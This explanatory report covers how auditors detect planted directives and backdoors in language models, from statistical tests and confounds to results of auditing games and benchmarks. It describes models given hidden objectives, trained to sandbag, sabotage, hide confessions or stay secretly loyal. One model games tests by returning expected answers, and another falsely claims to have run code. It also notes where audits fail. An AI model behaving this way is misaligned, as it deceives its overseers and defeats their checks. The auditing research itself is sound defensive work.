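An auditor would give a suspect model and a reference model the same varied prompts, then look for irrelevant subjects that come up more often in the suspect's replies. Good statistical tests can keep chance false alarms rare, but innocent causes, such as a stray detail in the prompt or a stored memory, need separate controls. Even a confirmed result doesn't show whether anyone authorised the change.

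### The test in steps

1. Write several hundred prompts with no subject in common, such as requests for recipes, tax advice and bedtime stories, and set half of them aside.
2. Give the other half to both models many times, with the same settings and a new conversation for each reply.
3. Have a reader who doesn't know which model wrote each reply note every subject that has no bearing on the request.
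4. For each of these subjects, compare how often it appears in the two sets of replies.
5. Repeat the comparison for the strongest candidates, using the prompts set aside in step 1.

Some test prompts should leave the model plenty of choice about what to write. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a story. A second model then saw two stories with different secrets and had to say which one went with a given word. This second model was right 79% of the time for the leakiest model, against 50% for guessing. With short jokes, accuracy stayed close to 50%, partly because the models kept telling the same ones. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets.

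No story contained the secret word, but when the word was "violin", one model described a slender stringed instrument with a bow. The reader in step 3 should therefore note subjects, not just count words. The result also suggests that a discreet line in a system prompt may show up in stories even if recipes look normal, though Holtzman and West didn't test an instruction that applied to only one topic.

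*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published procedure to these five steps. One language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a difference between the two models being compared. Another uses that difference to judge which model wrote each of a set of unlabeled replies to new prompts. Only differences that pass a statistical test count as findings.

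Pope and colleagues tested this by giving a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas, then questioning it on the subjects of the other 35. They recovered the hidden persona in every run, and on average 65% of the unrelated subjects were enough to reveal it. This was an easy case, because the instruction applied to every answer and many of the prompts asked about opinions and values.

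A second experiment produced behavior closer to the canal remark. Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a Llama model's weights, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often ignored the prompt and drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the USSR, and it described entertainers as political figures. The procedure also correctly reported no differences on questions about personality and values for a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It proposed 135 differences, and none passed the test.

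An audit can still fail if its prompts don't draw out the planted behavior. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared models on 1,000 prompts from real users and checked the results on 500 more. One model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this, because the model never stated the assumption in its responses to those prompts. Instead, they found shorter answers and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning but would not have helped an auditor identify its purpose.

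### How many replies to collect

If a planted directive puts its subject into a share $p$ of unrelated replies, the chance that $n$ independent replies contain no intrusion is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a planted directive intrudes in 1 in 10 replies, an auditor needs 29 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a rate of 1 in 512, which is how often the Harry Potter backdoor may have appeared in unprompted outputs, the auditor needs about 1,530. For a small rate $p$, the number needed is approximately $3/p$.

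The figure of 1 in 512 is very uncertain because it is based on a single sighting. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, so the auditor might need anywhere from fewer than 300 replies to 60,000.

The formula also assumes that the replies are independent, and replies to the same prompt usually aren't. If an auditor collects $m$ replies to each prompt and their correlation is $\rho$, then $n$ replies are worth only about

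$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, 1,500 replies are worth about 540. It is better to ask 1,500 different questions once each, then use repeats to find out which prompts bring a subject up reliably.

### Comparing two rates

Clean models also wander off topic, so the auditor has to compare rates. Suppose each model writes 1,500 replies, and 12 of the suspect's mention a canal for no reason, compared with 3 of the reference model's. The usual test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error:

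$$z = \frac{p_s - p_r}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_s} + \frac{1}{n_r}\right)}} = \frac{0.008 - 0.002}{0.00258} \approx 2.3$$

Here $p_s$ and $p_r$ are the suspect and reference models' rates, $n_s$ and $n_r$ are their numbers of replies, and $\bar{p}$ is the combined rate, 15 in 3,000. If the two models were equally likely to mention canals, a value this high would occur about 1% of the time.

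That approximation is rough with so few mentions. A safer calculation treats each of the 15 mentions as a coin toss, because if the two models had equal rates, each mention would be equally likely to come from either. The chance of at least 12 heads in 15 tosses is about 1.8%.

An auditor needs more replies to show that the rates differ than to see one intrusion. Even if the reference model never mentions canals, the suspect has to mention them five times before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the two rates were equal, the probability that all five mentions came from the suspect would be $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. If the suspect mentions canals in 1 of every 512 replies, the auditor would need about 4,700 replies from each model to have a 95% chance of seeing five mentions.

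Checking the result after every batch and stopping as soon as it looks significant makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a sequential test that keeps the false-alarm rate under control as evidence accumulates. The auditor can also set a tolerance for differences too small to matter. With hundreds of prompts, the test detected changes in the toxicity of a model's text and the quality of its translations.

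### Searching for an unknown subject

The 1.8% is only valid if the auditor had suspected canals beforehand. An auditor who doesn't know the subject has to check many candidates, and some will differ by chance. If a program compares 50,000 words and flags every word whose difference has a probability below 0.001, two equally clean models will produce about

$$50{,}000 \times 0.001 = 50$$

false alarms. The actual number would be somewhat lower, because a word has to appear at least ten times before the coin-toss test can give a probability below 0.001, and many words are rarer than that.

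The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, each word's p-value has to be no higher than $0.05/50{,}000$, or one in a million. "Canal" would then have to appear 20 times in the suspect model's replies and never in the reference model's. If it appears in 1 in 512 of the suspect model's replies, an auditor would need about 14,300 replies from each model for a 95% chance of detecting it.

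Retesting the flagged words on fresh prompts is an easier way to remove false alarms. If an auditor retests 50 words that were flagged by chance, using the same threshold of 0.001, the expected number flagged again is 0.05. The auditor has to use new replies, because retesting the old ones would flag the same 50 words.

Another option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues used. It limits the expected share of reported findings that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. The auditor sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

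$$P_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $P_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest probability and $q$ is the share of false findings the auditor will accept. The first $k$ candidates count as findings. When many differences are real, this finds more of them than Bonferroni does.

Automated auditors need a statistical correction for false alarms. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as an image generator drawing too many cats of one colour. Without statistical tests, an estimated 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. A correction reduced this to around the 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true findings by an average of 36% for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues then developed a method that found more true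 patterns with the same target and doesn't require the auditor to fix the number of candidates in advance.

An auditor could also first test whether the two models' writing differs at all. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) distinguished language models by comparing features of their text, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. It proposes using the same approach to detect a hidden prompt that shifts the overall tone while each reply looks normal. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a similar test for whether a provider has fine-tuned or replaced the model it claims to offer. These tests need far fewer comparisons than a scan of the vocabulary, but a positive result shows only that something has changed.

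### Details that carry over from the prompt

A difference that remains after all this is unlikely to be chance, but it may still have a cause other than tampering. One common cause is semantic leakage, in which irrelevant details in the prompt influence the output. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, asked GPT-4o to complete "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and it answered "eucalyptus leaves". When they asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes.

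They wrote 109 prompts of this kind, each with a control version that left out the detail, and gave them to 13 models. Their score is the share of pairs in which the detail brought the reply closer to it in meaning, so a model with no leakage would score 50%. On one measure of similarity the models scored 67% to 78%, and on another up to 86%. A score of 75% doesn't mean that three quarters of the replies leaked. If a share $s$ leaked and the rest split evenly, then

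$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.75$$

and $s$ is one half. That is still a great deal, though Gonen and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke leakage. Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than the others, so public chatbots may be especially prone to leakage.

A detail can leak into an answer about a different person. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, told models that Henry liked koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food. All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when the prompt was about one person. So if a model brings up a canal, the cause might be a houseboat mentioned anywhere earlier in a long conversation, rather than tampering.

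Suppose a model mentions canals when the prompt describes a cook who lives on a houseboat. The auditor can delete the houseboat and ask again. If the canals disappear, the houseboat was probably involved. But a backdoor that responds to part of its trigger would behave the same way, so the auditor should also give the original prompt to the reference model. If both models mention canals, it is ordinary leakage. If only the suspect model does, the houseboat may be triggering something planted.

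### Personas and stored memories

The irrelevant detail may be in text the auditor hasn't seen. Many chatbots let users choose a persona, and *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) reports that models bring up persona details in reply to unrelated messages, more often when the persona has more details. In the experiments in *Principled Personas* (2025), irrelevant persona attributes such as a name or a colour also often made models worse at their tasks.

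Chatbots may also store facts about a user and add them to the prompt in later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each accompanied by memories from another part of the user's life. A model failed a question if an irrelevant memory clearly affected at least one of three replies. The median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Ordinary conversations probably have much lower rates, because the researchers had searched for questions that made models fail.

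Memory features can cause false alarms by leading a model to mention the user's interests in unrelated answers. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on avoiding needless personal references when a question had nothing to do with the user's interests. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, depending on the memory system. An auditor should therefore repeat any suspicious prompt from a new account with no memories or chosen persona. If the off-topic subject still comes up, the user's settings aren't the cause.

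Swapping the memories is more informative than removing them. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly exchanged memories between test cases, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. An auditor could replace a memory of a canal holiday with one about chess. If chess starts turning up in recipes, the model is overusing its memories, whereas a directive planted elsewhere would make it keep mentioning canals. The auditor should also read the stored memories, in case someone other than the user added the one about the canal.

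### Specialisation, habits and the news

A model may favour a subject because its developer openly trained it to do so. If a waterways charity fine-tunes a chatbot on canal history, comparing it with a general-purpose model will make it look suspicious. A better reference would be another model trained for the same purpose, or a clean copy of the original model fine-tuned again on the data the charity declared. If a political message about the northern canal appeared in the charity's chatbot but not in the retrained copy, it would need another explanation.

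Haselhorst and colleagues used a control of this kind when they looked for political censorship. Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, had unusual activations on politically sensitive questions about China. To check whether chat training in general might cause this, they compared Llama 2 before and after its chat training and found no such effect. The cause was therefore probably something specific to Qwen's training, but they point out that the comparison can't show that anyone installed it deliberately.

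Verbal habits that training rewarded by accident, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, are harder to distinguish from planted directives. An auditor can compare releases to see when a habit began, but an accidental habit could look exactly like a planted one, and the auditor would need the training data and reward records to tell them apart.

Subjects in the news cause false alarms when the suspect has more recent training data than the reference model, or can search the web. During a referendum campaign, a model that has read thousands of articles about the northern canal may well mention it more often. The auditor can turn off web search and test models of about the same age from other companies. News coverage should affect all of them to some extent, while a directive planted in one model should affect only that model and any others trained on its output. A planted directive about a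 subject in the news would be harder to detect, because news coverage would explain part of the increase in mentions.

### How likely is a flagged model to have been tampered with?

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong about most of the models it flags if tampering is rare. Take these invented figures: someone has tampered with 1% of models, the test flags 60% of those, and it also flags 2% of the others. By Bayes' theorem,

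$$P(\text{tampering} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.60}{0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 23\%$$

Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 60 of the 100 tampered ones and 198 of the 9,900 untampered ones. A flag therefore raises the probability of tampering from 1% to 23%, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation. If a model passes, the probability falls to about 0.4%.

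If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 36 of the 60 tampered models and about 4 of the 198 others. A model that failed both tests would then have a 90% probability of having been tampered with. Errors due to chance are independent if the second test uses fresh replies, but errors caused by something other than tampering aren't. A chatbot with a rewarded habit would fail both tests, and so would the charity's chatbot if the auditor kept using the wrong reference model. The second test is therefore much more informative if it uses a different control or reference.

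### What records can add

Behavioural tests can't show whether a change was authorised, because the same line in a system prompt produces the same replies whoever approved it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that unusual output from a model with altered weights doesn't by itself identify where the change came from or whether anyone meant harm. To establish whether a change was authorised, an investigator needs to know who changed what, when, and with whose approval.

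*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes two basic questions for such an investigation: what model this is and how it has changed since its release. A file hash can help answer both. It is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change it. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends regularly checking that the hashes of the models a company is running match those of the approved versions. This is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly, leaving no fixed version to compare them with.

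Matching weights don't rule out a tampered prompt. *AI Integrity* gives the example of an attacker who swaps in a system prompt that contains the trigger for a backdoor. The company would also need to hash the live prompt, since a published copy may differ from it, as xAI's did.

An auditor can't tell from hashes and approval records what a change does. Converting a model to a more compact number format changes its hash even if its replies stay almost the same, while a single altered line in a prompt can affect every conversation. A matching hash also doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with the model. If someone slipped documents about the canal into the training data before the company approved the model, the approved file would contain the directive, and its hash would match at every check.

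## How often do audits find hidden behaviour in controlled trials?

In controlled trials, auditors have found hidden behaviour anywhere from almost never to almost always. They did best when the behaviour appeared in ordinary answers, when the model had learned it from documents describing it, or when they could read the training data. They did much worse when it appeared only in a narrow context. Few trials measured off-topic intrusion directly, but several give some idea of how much it helps auditors.

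### A hidden objective behind odd recipes

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game, a blind test in which some researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and others try to find it. Their model's secret objective was to exploit errors in reward models. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench*.

The objective showed up in ordinary answers as quirks. The model put chocolate in recipes where it made no sense, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* mentions that it recommended bottled water too often. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate might have looked for a directive about chocolate. To win, a team had to work out why the model had such unrelated habits.

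People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The data search and the internal tools were key to winning, so odd answers alone were seldom enough. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop it.

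### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench, released in February 2026, contains 56 models, so it can help show which kinds of behaviour are easy to find, which a test on one model can't. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers used two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. They trained half the models on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared, and the other half on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To discourage confessions, they either trained the model to imitate answers with the confessions edited out, or used a stricter method that also penalised confessing.

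The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a limited investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour, which is a generous way to score an audit. The researchers ran each set of tools 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results can't show how often the agent would have wrongly flagged a clean model.

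| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the start of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

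The helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results. Without it, the same tools did no better than chat. Tools for reading activations sometimes did better than chat, but none matched the top three.

The best tool owed its success almost entirely to the models trained on documents. On these it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with the stricter kind. Since the two halves of the benchmark are the same size, its rate on models trained on demonstrations must have been about

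$$2 \times 58.0\% - \frac{86.6\% + 82.6\%}{2} \approx 31\%$$

A model trained on documents that describe a behaviour will readily write new documents that describe it too, as Contrastive Decoding Diffing also showed. Demonstrations don't contain a description of the behaviour. For models trained on demonstrations and given the stricter training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

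Someone planting a directive could therefore make an audit harder by training the model on examples of the behaviour instead of explanations of it. SVD truncation, the weight-difference method tested on the same models, had the same weakness.

### Behaviours that show in most answers

If intrusion helps auditors, they should find a behaviour more often when it appears whatever the user asks, and the results broadly fit this. *AuditBench* reports that flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion appeared in nearly every response, and the agent reliably identified all of them through chat. The agent often did not encounter behaviours that depended on context, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

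| Behaviour | When it should appear | Found with chat alone | Found with another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, emotional bonding, self-promotion | In nearly every answer | Reliably | Not needed |
| Protecting animals | When a user might harm them | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with Petri's summaries |
| Deferring to users | When the user is wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64, with Petri's summaries |
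| Scepticism about AI regulation | When specific laws come up | 1 of 16 runs | 15 of 16, continuing raw text with a helper |
| Praising Anthropic's researchers | When the user is one | Rarely | 14 or 15 of 16, writing user messages with a helper |

The figures for AI regulation come from the model that was trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. The figures for praising researchers come from two models, one trained on documents and one on demonstrations.

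Animal protection doesn't fit the pattern. It is supposed to depend on context, yet the agent found it through chat in 94% of runs. The behaviour may have spread to other conversations, or the agent may have been likely to ask about animals. An auditor who happens to raise the right subject can find a narrow behaviour even if it never intrudes on other topics.

The last row shows another way to find a behaviour that appears only in a narrow context. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim, compared the answers with those it got when claiming to work at another company, and saw the favouritism. The condition for the favouritism had appeared in text that no ordinary user would see, much as backdoored models recite their triggers.

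AuditBench is the largest available test of how detection depends on how widely a behaviour appears, but it doesn't isolate the effect of off-topic intrusion, because its behaviours also differ in how conspicuous they are and how easily an auditor would think of them. Flattery is also a manner of answering rather than a subject, so finding it in every answer is different from finding an unrelated subject, such as a canal in a lentil recipe. A cleaner experiment would plant one subject in several models and vary only how often it came up in unrelated answers.

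### The same preference, concealed and amplified

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, came closer to that experiment. They gave small Llama models a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta and measured two rates. The preference rate was how often a model named its favourite in answer to 50 relevant questions, such as one about favourite animals. The leakage rate was how often the word appeared in answers to 60 open-ended questions about other things. They then picked a point in training at which the preference rate had risen but the leakage rate was still normal.

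Petri, instructed to look for unusual preferences, identified the liking for owls in 37% of 30 sessions and the liking for Fanta in 33%. The AuditBench agent's rates were 13% and 17%. An audit can thus find a hidden preference without it leaking, presumably because an auditor looking for preferences will sometimes ask about animals or drinks.

Talaei and colleagues then made the preference leak. They took the original model, froze its weights and put a small set of trainable numbers, called a cartridge, in front of its input. They trained the cartridge to reproduce the suspect model's probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts. It was far too small to copy every difference between the two models. In their account, the difference in logits has two parts:

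$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{bias}} + \Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

The bias raises the same few words on every prompt, while the other changes from fine-tuning vary across prompts. On unrelated prompts, these other changes can offset the bias. If the bias raises "Fanta" by 2 and the other changes lower it by 1.8, the suspect model shows an increase of only 0.2. A cartridge with room for little besides the bias would show most of the increase of 2.

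With the cartridge, Petri's success rate rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta, and the other agent's rose to 30% and 67%. Larger adapters also raised the Fanta preference rate to 70% or more, but Petri succeeded in only 47% of sessions with them. A strong preference was therefore not enough for reliable detection, which suggests that Fanta turning up in answers to other questions helped Petri.

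The method may have worked partly because of how the researchers planted the preference. They had trained the suspect model to imitate a model with a system prompt, and a cartridge affects a model in much the same way as a prompt. However, they report similar amplification in a second family of models and after further training.

### Evidence that the agent missed

An intrusion helps only if the auditor recognises it. AuditBench checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, then compared this with the auditing agent's success. Tools that produced good evidence often failed to help the agent, which the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap.

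The agent never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools misled the agent. Steering models toward honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. This helps explain why adding Petri cut the number of successful runs for animal protection from 60 to 37.

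The agent also had trouble inferring the hidden behaviour from the evidence. One model hid its failures on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. One of its active internal features represented the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A stray remark about a canal would be easier to describe than either behaviour, but the agent could still dismiss it as a digression.

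Some of the failures may have occurred because the models showed their hidden behaviour only weakly, rather than because of the agent. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models and kept only the seven that showed their stated behaviour clearly enough. In the main Llama set, every model showed its behaviour more than an untrained one did, but some showed it more strongly than others.

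### Clean models among the suspects

Trials that include clean models are much harder for auditors who rely on odd behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which a team had to find models that were hiding their abilities on tests. Two of the five models were doing so. The opposing team had also given models harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

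After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two with hidden abilities and wrongly flagged all three without them, largely because the odd habits made ordinary transcripts look suspicious. The habits also set off detectors that read the activations. In a further 80 hours, with permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities every time, but it sometimes also improved the models that had no hidden abilities.

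This is the most discouraging result for an auditor who treats any strange habit as a sign of tampering. Somebody had planted the double negatives, so the auditors were right that something was odd, but they misinterpreted what it meant.

Auditing worked much better in a later game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit, and they also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made incriminating examples easier to find.

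The automated auditor identified only one of the three models in its report, although it almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, of which it had produced about 2,100. The other two models' average scores looked no worse than the benign models', because all five misbehaved in various minor ways. The researcher caught these two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those for unprompted bizarre behaviour. Averaging could easily hide rare intrusions in the same way.

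### Auditing a fine-tuning job

A company that sells fine-tuning has an advantage over most auditors, because it holds the customer's training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent this access and had it score the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. They tested it on five benign jobs and eight attacks meant to produce harmful models, auditing each 20 times.

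With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected 1.4% when it could only question the two models, and 23.1% when it could read the training data but not question either model. Most of the attacks stayed dormant until someone used the right cipher, trigger or system prompt, and the agent learned these from the data. In one audit, it worked out a substitution cipher from three examples, used it to ask the model how to make a bomb, and decoded the reply.

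The 56.2% is less solid than it looks. There were 100 audits of benign jobs, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. If the agent had to avoid even that one, its detection rate with the same tools fell to 6.2%. Pooling ten audits made the result steadier. With only the data and the ability to question the models, the pooled version detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. If 1% of fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the headline rates would make a flag correct about 36% of the time:

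$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.562}{0.01 \times 0.562 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 36\%$$

Some of the false alarms had a real cause, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. For example, one benign model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

### Behaviour with a narrow trigger

Auditors without the training data do poorly against behaviour with a narrow trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six base models, with triggers such as the word "pls". Their auditor had the weights and knew what bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean reference model. No method they tried uncovered every backdoor.

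The most successful method inserted about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked each candidate by how often it produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. An auditor might do worse, since the researchers had put the trigger on the list. Three methods that searched for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found it, only general-purpose strings that made the models misbehave. Such strings are evidence of a weak model but not of a planted trigger.

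Ranking first could also be meaningless. On one backdoored safety classifier, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so almost any of them would have looked like a trigger.

Waiting for an intrusion would have worked no better for many of these models. One group responded in a hostile tone when the trigger was present, but did so only 1% to 3% of the time without it. When planted behaviour did appear without the trigger, it was on prompts close to the trigger in meaning. For example, a model trained to stop refusing requests when the prompt included any of various names for Joe Biden also stopped refusing when the prompt named Donald Trump or Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

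Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for side effects on ordinary tests. In some backdoored models, scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10 points, while scores on three other tests barely changed. But they measured the changes against clean models with matching training, which the auditor in their scenario would not have.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors with chat access could hardly tell a model trained to be secretly loyal from one without that training when they did not know whom it favoured.

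Training offers a way to test for a narrow behaviour without knowing its context. Kane and colleagues made five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks produced the behaviour about as often in clean controls as in these models. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of the behaviour while updating only a small share of its trainable parameters. They compared the result with unrestricted training:

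$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})}$$

Here $e$ measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour after $t$ training steps, and $p$ is the share of parameters updated. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts needs less change to show it in all of them, so its $R$ is higher. When 5% of parameters were updated, all five models learned their own hidden behaviour faster than the controls did. The method also distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model, using examples related but not identical to the hidden behaviour.

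The auditor still has to guess the behaviour. An auditor who suspected a bias toward public works could train the model on praise for canals, but the method itself would give them no reason to choose canals. An off-topic remark from the model could prompt that guess, and the training test could then help to check it.

### Fixations in released models

Researchers have also found unplanned behaviour in publicly released models. Kane and colleagues tested a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that caused this. With 5% of parameters updated, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for two behaviours the search had not found, raging at users and recommending hard drugs.

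That is a false claim rather than a fixation on a subject. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is much closer to the canal remark. OpenAI found it by following up complaints, not through a blind audit. The goblins appeared in ordinary answers and nobody had trained the model to conceal them, so the habit resembled AuditBench's easy cases more than a backdoor.
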